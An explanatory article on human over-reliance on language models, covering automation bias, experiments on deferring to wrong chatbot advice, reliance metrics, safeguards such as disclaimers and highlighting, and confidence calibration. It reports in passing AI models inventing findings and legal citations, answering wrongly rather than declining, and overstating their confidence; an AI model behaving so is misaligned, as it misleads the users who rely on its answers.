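# Reducing over-reliance on language models: reliability signals, user training and human checking of AI output

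## What over-reliance is and why people defer to language models

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and people act on the wrong ones more than they should. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong or worse than what the person would have done alone. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that would have improved the result.

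Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give before leaving her flat. It answers one month, but her lease requires two. If she gives one month's notice without checking the lease, she has over-relied on the chatbot and will probably pay an extra month's rent. She could lose the same amount by under-relying on it, if the chatbot correctly answers two months but she ignores it because she is sure one is enough and has heard that chatbots make things up.

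In both versions, reliance is what the tenant does with the answer, while trust is her attitude to the chatbot. She may distrust chatbots and follow this one anyway because the deadline is midnight and she cannot find the lease. Or she may trust it and still check the lease because a month's rent is a lot of money. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether anyone over-relies. Measuring over-reliance requires observing what people do with both right and wrong answers. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means the tenant follows the AI when it is right and her own judgment when it is wrong.

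### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Psychologists encountered over-reliance in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms long before chatbots. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including correct evidence. For example, a pilot may shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, although the other instruments read normal. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop watching a system they believe is sound. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links complacency to divided attention, since it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. On one China Airlines flight, an engine lost power and the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate, which hid the problem from the crew. When they switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled to the right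 and descended steeply.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known explanation of why people supervise machines badly. It describes industrial plants whose designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the result and take over when it failed. Vigilance experiments had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is also hard because control skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the automation fails. Making operators keep a log does little to keep them attentive, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

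Bainbridge's sharpest point is that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person can, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are right. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The half-hour limit applies only loosely to someone reading a chatbot's answer, because she does not watch an unchanging display for hours. The point about checking applies much more closely, because the tenant asked the chatbot about something she did not know. Her one advantage over the plant operator is that she can check the answer against her lease.

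Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". The standard evidence of disuse is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how well past students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

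People who had watched the model make forecasts chose it less often than people who had not, even though choosing it would have earned them more on average than choosing the human ($1.78 against $1.38). Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held in a task about airline passengers, where the human forecasters' average error was nearly twice the model's. Seeing the model err always lowered people's confidence in it, but their confidence in the human mostly stayed the same after they saw a human make larger errors.

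These participants learned the true result after every forecast. Chatbot users seldom do, which may help explain why language models don't provoke the same reaction as reliably. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Hallucinations had made no difference to the trust of 49% of respondents, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complicated to understand completely. Much research since then has aimed for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand, rather than unshaken trust or a general loss of it.

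### What language models add

It is harder to learn where a chatbot fails than where an autopilot does, because an autopilot does one job while a chatbot answers questions about leases, rashes and film trivia in the same even tone. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues in Valencia found in 2024 that the newer models at the time were more accurate than their predecessors but also more likely to give a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, when a question was beyond their ability.

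The way language models write also leads people to believe them. A fluent, specific answer is at least some evidence that a person knows the subject, but it is weak evidence that a language model does because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, fabricated content is written in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants rated a chatbot as more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". Friendliness has a similar effect. In experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

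Readers who do not know a subject often cannot spot a language model's errors. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise one of his own papers, a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. Claude reported a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study did not look at memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. He noticed the error only because he had written the paper. Experts can also miss errors if they do not check the output. In 2023, lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had made up.

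A language model's answer is often partly right and partly wrong. In a University of Oxford experiment, participants worked through medical scenarios written by doctors and decided what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Those who used language models made no better decisions than those who searched online or used their own judgement. One reason was that the replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants had trouble telling them apart.

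### How far people follow wrong answers

Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported making mistakes at work from relying on it too much. These figures are self-reported, and an unchecked answer may be correct. To measure over-reliance directly, an experimenter has to know that the advice is wrong.

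In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in online text, so a language model is likely to invent them. They chose a model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got these questions wrong. Only some participants had access to its answers, but everyone was free to write "I don't know" or leave the question blank.

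Participants chose whether to consult the AI in the first four experiments, but in experiment 4 its answer appeared automatically. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer and the share they got right, where Marcoccia and colleagues report it.

| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
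| 1a | 314 | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The much-quoted fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of these drops and comes from experiment 1b alone. Pooled over the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, which only experiment 2 measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combined these results as though they came from one group of people. The direction is the same in every row, and the fall in accuracy is the more informative result. The number of correct answers would not have dropped if the AI had only led people to guess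 where they would otherwise have left a blank. Some participants must have given up an answer that they knew, or could have reached, for a wrong one. This is unusual, since people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even when they would do better to move further.

Financial incentives helped a little. Paid participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 2, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, high enough to justify answering, but they lost about six cents a question on average, compared with roughly one cent for paid participants without AI. In experiment 4, payment recovered 7 of the 20 percentage points of accuracy lost with AI, but only 6 of the 34 points lost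 in willingness to decline. The data did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining. Payment and AI acted largely independently, and AI had a far larger effect. Where participants could choose whether to consult the AI, payment also made them consult it somewhat less, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3.

A model that is nearly always wrong is atypical. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three were often right, though they all failed on the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. The 9% figure measures accuracy when the advice is bad, not how often advice is bad. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually correct. The payments were also small, and the questions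 were all of one unusual kind. Still, the result fits the "cognitive surrender" that Shaw and Nave, at Wharton, described earlier in 2026.

### When deferring makes sense

If the AI is usually right, following it is usually sensible. In a UK trial with 2,302 people, 75% of those who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The advice rarely broke safety guidelines, so the 75% figure alone does not show over-reliance. The stakes and the time that checking takes also matter. One respondent told Ryser and colleagues, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but gave a figure of 70 to 80% for things that had to be correct.

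A little arithmetic shows what is at issue. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right and a person alone would get 60. If she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, she does best to follow it every time, and scores 90. Now suppose a warning makes her reject 30 answers at random. Of the 70 she accepts, 63 are right. Of the 30 she works out for herself she gets about 18, for a total of 81. She has accepted fewer wrong answers than before and done worse. Had she rejected only the ten wrong answers, and managed those as well as she manages questions in general, she would have scored 96. (In practice she would probably gain less, since questions that defeat the chatbot may well be hard for her too.)

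In the film experiments, by contrast, a participant who refused every piece of AI advice would almost always have been right to do so. Blanket distrust looks like good judgement in that setting, but it would make people reject a lot of correct advice from an AI that is nearly always right. People need to rely on AI selectively, even with better models. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models improve, their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect, which is similar to the difficulty Bainbridge's plant operators faced.

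Developers can try to reduce over-reliance by changing the model, for example by training it to express doubt. Three other kinds of safeguard work outside the model. Reliability signals are information shown with an answer that bears on how likely it is to be right, such as a confidence score, a highlighted phrase, a warning or a source. User training teaches people when to trust an answer. Working arrangements can require a person to check AI output before anyone acts on it. The tenant might see a note that notice periods depend on the contract, take a short course on common chatbot errors, or have a letting agent compare her letter with the lease before she sends it.

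## How to tell whether a safeguard works

A warning can make people accept fewer wrong answers by making them reject more answers overall, both correct and wrong, as in the earlier example of the user who turned down 30 answers at random. To test whether a safeguard does better than that, researchers have to show participants both correct and wrong advice and know what each participant would have answered without the advice.

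### Two answers and four outcomes

Researchers usually test whether a safeguard works with a two-stage design, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this design.

The person's first answer is needed because people and AI often agree anyway. If the tenant already believed she had to give two months' notice and the chatbot says the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed measuring reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. The person can then switch to the AI's answer or keep her own, and either choice can be right or wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*,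 adapted the scheme to language models and gave the four outcomes these names.

| | The advice was better | The advice was no better |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed the AI | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative LLM reliance (NL), or over-reliance |
| Person kept her own answer | Negative self-reliance (NS), or under-reliance | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

Two rates summarise the table. Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of good advice that people followed. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that they rejected.

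RLR = PL / (PL + NS)

RSR = PS / (PS + NL)

Someone who accepts everything has an RLR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who refuses everything has the reverse. Perfectly appropriate reliance would put both at 1. Bo and colleagues also combine them in an appropriate reliance ratio (ARR):

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

Since 1 − RSR is the share of bad advice that people followed, a ratio of 1 means they followed good and bad advice equally often. A higher ratio is better, but it can be misleadingly high for people who follow hardly any advice. A participant who follows 10% of the good advice and 5% of the bad has a ratio of 2, while one who follows 90% of the good and 50% of the bad has a ratio of only 1.8. Yet if the AI is better in half of the disagreements, the second participant makes the right choice 70% of the time and the first about 53%. It is safer to look at the two rates separately.

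When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. Weight of advice (WoA) measures how far they go:

WoA = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate toward the advice they are given. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. Someone who guesses 600 jellybeans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure does not reflect whether the advice was good.

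Some researchers score the same behaviour differently. If a person and the AI give different wrong answers and she keeps hers, Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out, while Bo and colleagues count it as positive self-reliance because switching would have gained her nothing. If both give the same wrong answer and she keeps it, an older scheme, used in about half of the reviewed studies, counts this as over-reliance, although the AI did not change her answer. Some studies also report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, as *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) does alongside the two rates. Agreement and switching both fall when people become warier, whether or not the advice was wrong.

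### Separating caution from discrimination

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a signal from noise, and it can separate their general caution from their ability to tell signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI output, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice.

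In a simple model, a reader accepts a piece of advice if it seems sound enough to her. Correct advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but not always. She can accept less wrong advice by raising her threshold, but she will also reject more correct advice. She can avoid that tradeoff by getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

In the version that Berger and colleagues use, following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The hit rate H is therefore the RLR, and the false alarm rate F is 1 − RSR. Two formulas turn them into separate measures of discrimination (d′, read "d prime") and caution (c):

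d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it.

Suppose a reader accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. After a warning appears, she accepts 50% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones. Her over-reliance has dropped by two thirds, but d′ is still 1. Only c has changed, from −0.5 to 0.5, so the warning has made her more cautious but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

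The formulas also apply to people who check a document. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses them to score tests in which a candidate corrects AI-assisted work. A hit is an error corrected, and a false alarm is a true statement changed. This reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Such tests contain few errors, so candidates often catch all of them or none. The hit rate is then 1 or 0, where z is infinite, and the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count.

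*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu et al., 2024) compares people's payoffs with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It measures separately how much people lose by following the AI at the wrong overall rate and how much they lose by failing to tell the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't.

The distinction matters because people do not always need more caution. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from studies of 2019 to 2024, in which 1,229 people judged items such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. These rates give a c of about 0.6 and a d′ of about 0.4, so people were cautious and poor at telling good advice from bad.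 The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, but people's final answers were right in only about 52%, so they would have done better to switch every time. A warning that made them more cautious would have done harm.

### A test of three safeguards

Bo and colleagues used the two-stage design to compare three safeguards for language models. They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of items in two jars, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans. Neither task required specialist knowledge, and a search engine would not have helped with either.

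The advice came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and participants saw it in one of four forms. The control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group got an implicit answer, which was an argument for one option without naming it on the logic questions and a calculation without the last step on the jar problems.

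Half of the logic advice was meant to be correct and half wrong, and the jar advice ranged from far too low to far too high. Participants were paid $1.28, plus up to 26 cents for correct answers both before and after they saw the advice.

On the logic questions, 36.0% of first answers and 46.1% of second answers were correct. If participants had always sided with whoever was right, 62.1% of their second answers would have been correct. The table shows how they handled disagreements. For the jars, people count as following the AI if they moved more than halfway towards its number.

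| Form of advice | Logic: RLR | Logic: RSR | Logic: ARR | Jars: RLR | Jars: RSR | Jars: ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer both made people reject significantly more bad advice. But people who saw them also followed less of the good advice, by 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. Neither drop was statistically significant, though with about 100 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Only the disclaimer raised both rates, and only it significantly improved the ratio.

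A signal detection analysis of the published rates gives similar results. Highlighting raised c, the measure of caution, from −0.28 to 0.13, but raised d′, the measure of discrimination, only from 0.26 to 0.36, so it mostly made people more cautious. The implicit answer had a d′ of 0.53 and a c of 0.06. The disclaimer had the highest d′, at 0.70, and barely changed c, which was −0.20. These are rough figures for whole groups, because two questions are too few to estimate one person's discrimination.

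Bo and colleagues' results don't show that a one-line disclaimer solves the problem. They tested the ratio four times for each of the three safeguards, once on the logic questions and at three different thresholds on the jars. Of these twelve tests, only the disclaimer's on the logic questions gave a significant result, with a p-value of 0.04. Twelve tests could easily produce one such result by chance even if none of the safeguards worked. None of the safeguards made the second answers significantly more accurate either. One reason may be that most first answers were wrong, so many people who rightly rejected bad advice kept a wrong answer of their own.

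None of the safeguards significantly improved the ratio on the jar task. The implicit answer made people reject more bad advice, but also follow much less good advice. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as following it, RLR fell from 0.91 in the control group to 0.67 with the implicit answer. Participants had to do the last step of the sum themselves to find out what the AI recommended, and some probably didn't bother. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt the AI's number outright, though they still moved towards it.

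The safeguards also differed in how much time they took. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. The disclaimer barely changed this ratio, while highlighting raised it significantly on both tasks. The implicit answer raised it most, to nearly double the control group's ratio on the jar task. People who took longer did not reliably make better decisions.

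Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people followed bad advice or rejected good advice than when they decided correctly. When the four groups were analysed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting, the safeguard meant to show people where to be doubtful. The disclaimer did better among people who followed the AI, whose confidence rose less when the advice was wrong. People who used chatbots more often rated the advice more highly but did not rely on it differently, which is another reason not to measure reliance with a questionnaire about trust.

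### What caution costs when the AI is usually right

The AI's advice in this experiment was wrong about as often as it was right, which makes caution look cheap. Let p be the share of disagreements in which the AI has the better answer. The share of disagreements that people resolve correctly is then:

p × RLR + (1 − p) × RSR

With the rates from the logic questions, the result depends heavily on p.

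| Form of advice | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Disclaimer | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Implicit answer | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

When the AI is right in half of disagreements (p = 0.5), people shown highlighting are right in 57% of them, compared with 55% for the control group. At p = 0.9, the figures are 53% and 64%. Highlighting therefore helps only when p is below about 0.56, and the implicit answer helps only when p is below about 0.70. The disclaimer does better than the control at every value of p because it raised both rates. At p = 0.9, someone who always followed the AI would do better than all four groups, because she would be right in 90% of disagreements.

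A p of 0.9 is plausible. Because p compares the model with the user, it depends on both. The chatbot in the earlier example gets 90% of questions right. If a person gets 60% right alone, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the chatbot is right and the person wrong on 36% of questions, and the reverse is true on 6%. That makes p about 0.86. For an expert who also gets 90% right, p is 0.5, so she can be much more sceptical of the chatbot.

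Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show the same thing for yes-or-no decisions without a first answer. If people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, their expected accuracy is:

(1 − a) + (2a − 1) × A

If an AI is 70% accurate, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of its recommendations that people follow makes their decisions four points less accurate. If the AI is 90% accurate, the same drop makes them eight points less accurate. General caution therefore reduces accuracy more as models improve, and a safeguard that helped with a weak model may do harm with a better one.

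People may change how they rely on AI as it gets better. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI and under-relied on less skilled AI. A safeguard might therefore still be useful with a good model if people had begun to accept nearly all its output.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 1,000 disagreements at p = 0.9, highlighting would prevent people from following bad advice 18 times and lead them to reject good advice 126 more times. Highlighting is therefore worthwhile only if following bad advice is more than seven times as bad as rejecting good advice, as it might be with a drug dose. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also accounts for the stakes, describing over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for them and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

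### What these experiments leave out

Researchers plant errors because a participant answering 20 questions with an AI that is right 95% of the time would see only about one mistake, and measuring how people respond to mistakes would then take a great many participants. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, used an AI that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Such an experiment can still estimate RLR and RSR, but its overall accuracy figures do not carry over to ordinary use. RLR and RSR may not carry over either, since people who keep meeting errors may become suspicious. Bo and colleagues altered some of GPT-4o's recommendations to get the mix they wanted, and errors planted this way may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes on its own.

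The two-stage design creates its own distortions because participants must answer before they see the AI's answer. Many people ask a chatbot before they have thought about the question, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that those who have already committed to an answer may cling to it. Bo and colleagues accept that asking for an answer first can make people think harder, which is also the purpose of safeguards that withhold the AI's answer. Their control group may therefore have over-relied less than ordinary users do. The bonus may also have influenced participants, because someone who was unsure could improve their chance of earning something by giving a different answer each time.

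Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. The studies focused more on over-reliance than on under-reliance, which makes it easy to mistake a safeguard that only makes people cautious for one that works. Most also looked at one-off interactions. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants finished within 9 minutes and 44 seconds, so the disclaimer was still new to them. People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it, which is called alarm fatigue in hospitals.

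People seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and a conversation can run to many turns. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to ordinary work. In the study, 77 people ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that supplied planted misinformation. The researchers checked how much of it ended up in the finished work, and recorded clicks, scrolling and pasting. People who over-relied tended to skip the instructions at the start and copy whole sections of the chatbot's answers, while those who over-relied less read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. Some heavy over-reliers hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the false information. The study's design also pushed people towards the AI, because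 they could not meet the time limits without it.

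## How reliability signals are computed

A confidence score can help people tell good answers from bad only if it tends to be higher for the good ones. People may ignore or misread even an accurate score, but an uninformative one won't help them however it is displayed. Researchers therefore also test the signals without users, by checking them against answers already known to be right or wrong.

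### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its answers at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, its answers at 60% about 60% of the time, and so on. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and take the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

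ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and each band holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

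Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it does not measure calibration alone.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the chatbot in the example with two others that give the same answers but state different confidence.

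| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.216 | 0.64 |
| 80% or 55% | 0 | 0.204 | 0.64 |
| Always 67.5% | 0 | 0.219 | 0.50 |

The third chatbot always states its average accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this problem. Someone with time to check 50 answers from the first chatbot can pick the 50 with lower confidence and will find 69% of the errors. With the third chatbot, she has to pick at random and can expect to find half of them. The two chatbots have almost the same Brier score, so she would hardly notice this difference by comparing those scores.

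The second chatbot shows that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer with enough questions whose answers are known can find that answers marked "95%" are right 80% of the time, and relabel them. Relabelling doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so the AUROC stays at 0.64. The AUROC matters most for choosing which answers to check, while calibration matters when someone has to decide whether a single answer is safe enough to act on.

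There are six main ways to compute a signal.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities the model computes as it writes | A number for each word or answer | Almost none | Sensitive to wording, and often unavailable to outsiders |
| Stated confidence | A question to the model about its answer | A percentage or label | One short reply | Often too high, and changes with the question |
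| Repeated samples | Many answers to the same question | Share of samples that agree | Often 10 to 50 times one answer | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples, grouped by meaning | A measure of their spread | The samples plus the grouping | Misses errors the model repeats |
| Several models | Answers from different models | Agreement or disagreement | At least one run per model | Misses errors the models share |
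| Conformal methods | Any score above, plus questions with checked answers | An answer with a guaranteed error rate | People's time to check the sample | Guarantee fails if new questions differ |

### Token probabilities

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single letter, so the probability of that letter is a direct estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

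Longer answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model splitting its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". So a low probability may mean only that the model could have worded the same answer differently. Some of the low-probability words that Bo and colleagues highlighted may just have had good synonyms.

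Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, cause a different problem. The working usually settles the answer, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even when the working is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using questions that require combining facts from several passages. The average probability of the answer tokens had a very poor ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the methods they compared. It would have been a fairly good signal if its values had been recalibrated.

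### Asking the model how confident it is

Many companies do not release their models' token probabilities, but anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked this of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

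Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. The best scores may make the models look better than they are, because the categories differ so much in difficulty. A model can score well by stating nearly 100% confidence on arithmetic and 25% on kiosks, but the difficulty of ordinary questions is seldom so easy to recognize.

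Even the newest models' confidence estimates can be far off on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

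The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, these figures are rough. Choosing problems by the model's own ratings also tends to favor those it overrated, so the gap might be smaller on problems somebody else chose. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, whereas chatbot users usually ask about an answer they already have.

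The confidence a model reports also depends on how the user asks for it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored nothing. The formats barely correlated with one another (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25). Part of the reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, so they varied little. But the models also passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. If those numbers were real estimates, the models should have answered, because answering with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns none.

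Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found a similar problem with computer code. They asked six models to write programs that predict children's risk from past child-welfare records. Such records can mislead because some of the children received services that lowered their risk. They then asked each model how confident it was that its choice of records avoided this distortion, once as a percentage and once as a category. For both questions, models could answer "N/A" if their program did not try to avoid it.

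The percentage question produced 424 N/A answers and the category question 97, including 36 that also named a category. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model answered N/A to the percentage question but gave a confidence category for the same code. The reverse happened four times. The wording of the N/A option also differed between the two questions, so the change of scale may not be the only cause. The difference would matter to a user because N/A was a good warning of failure. In the percentage format, models answered N/A for 306 of the 410 programs that failed to deal with the distortion and 104 of the 830 that succeeded.

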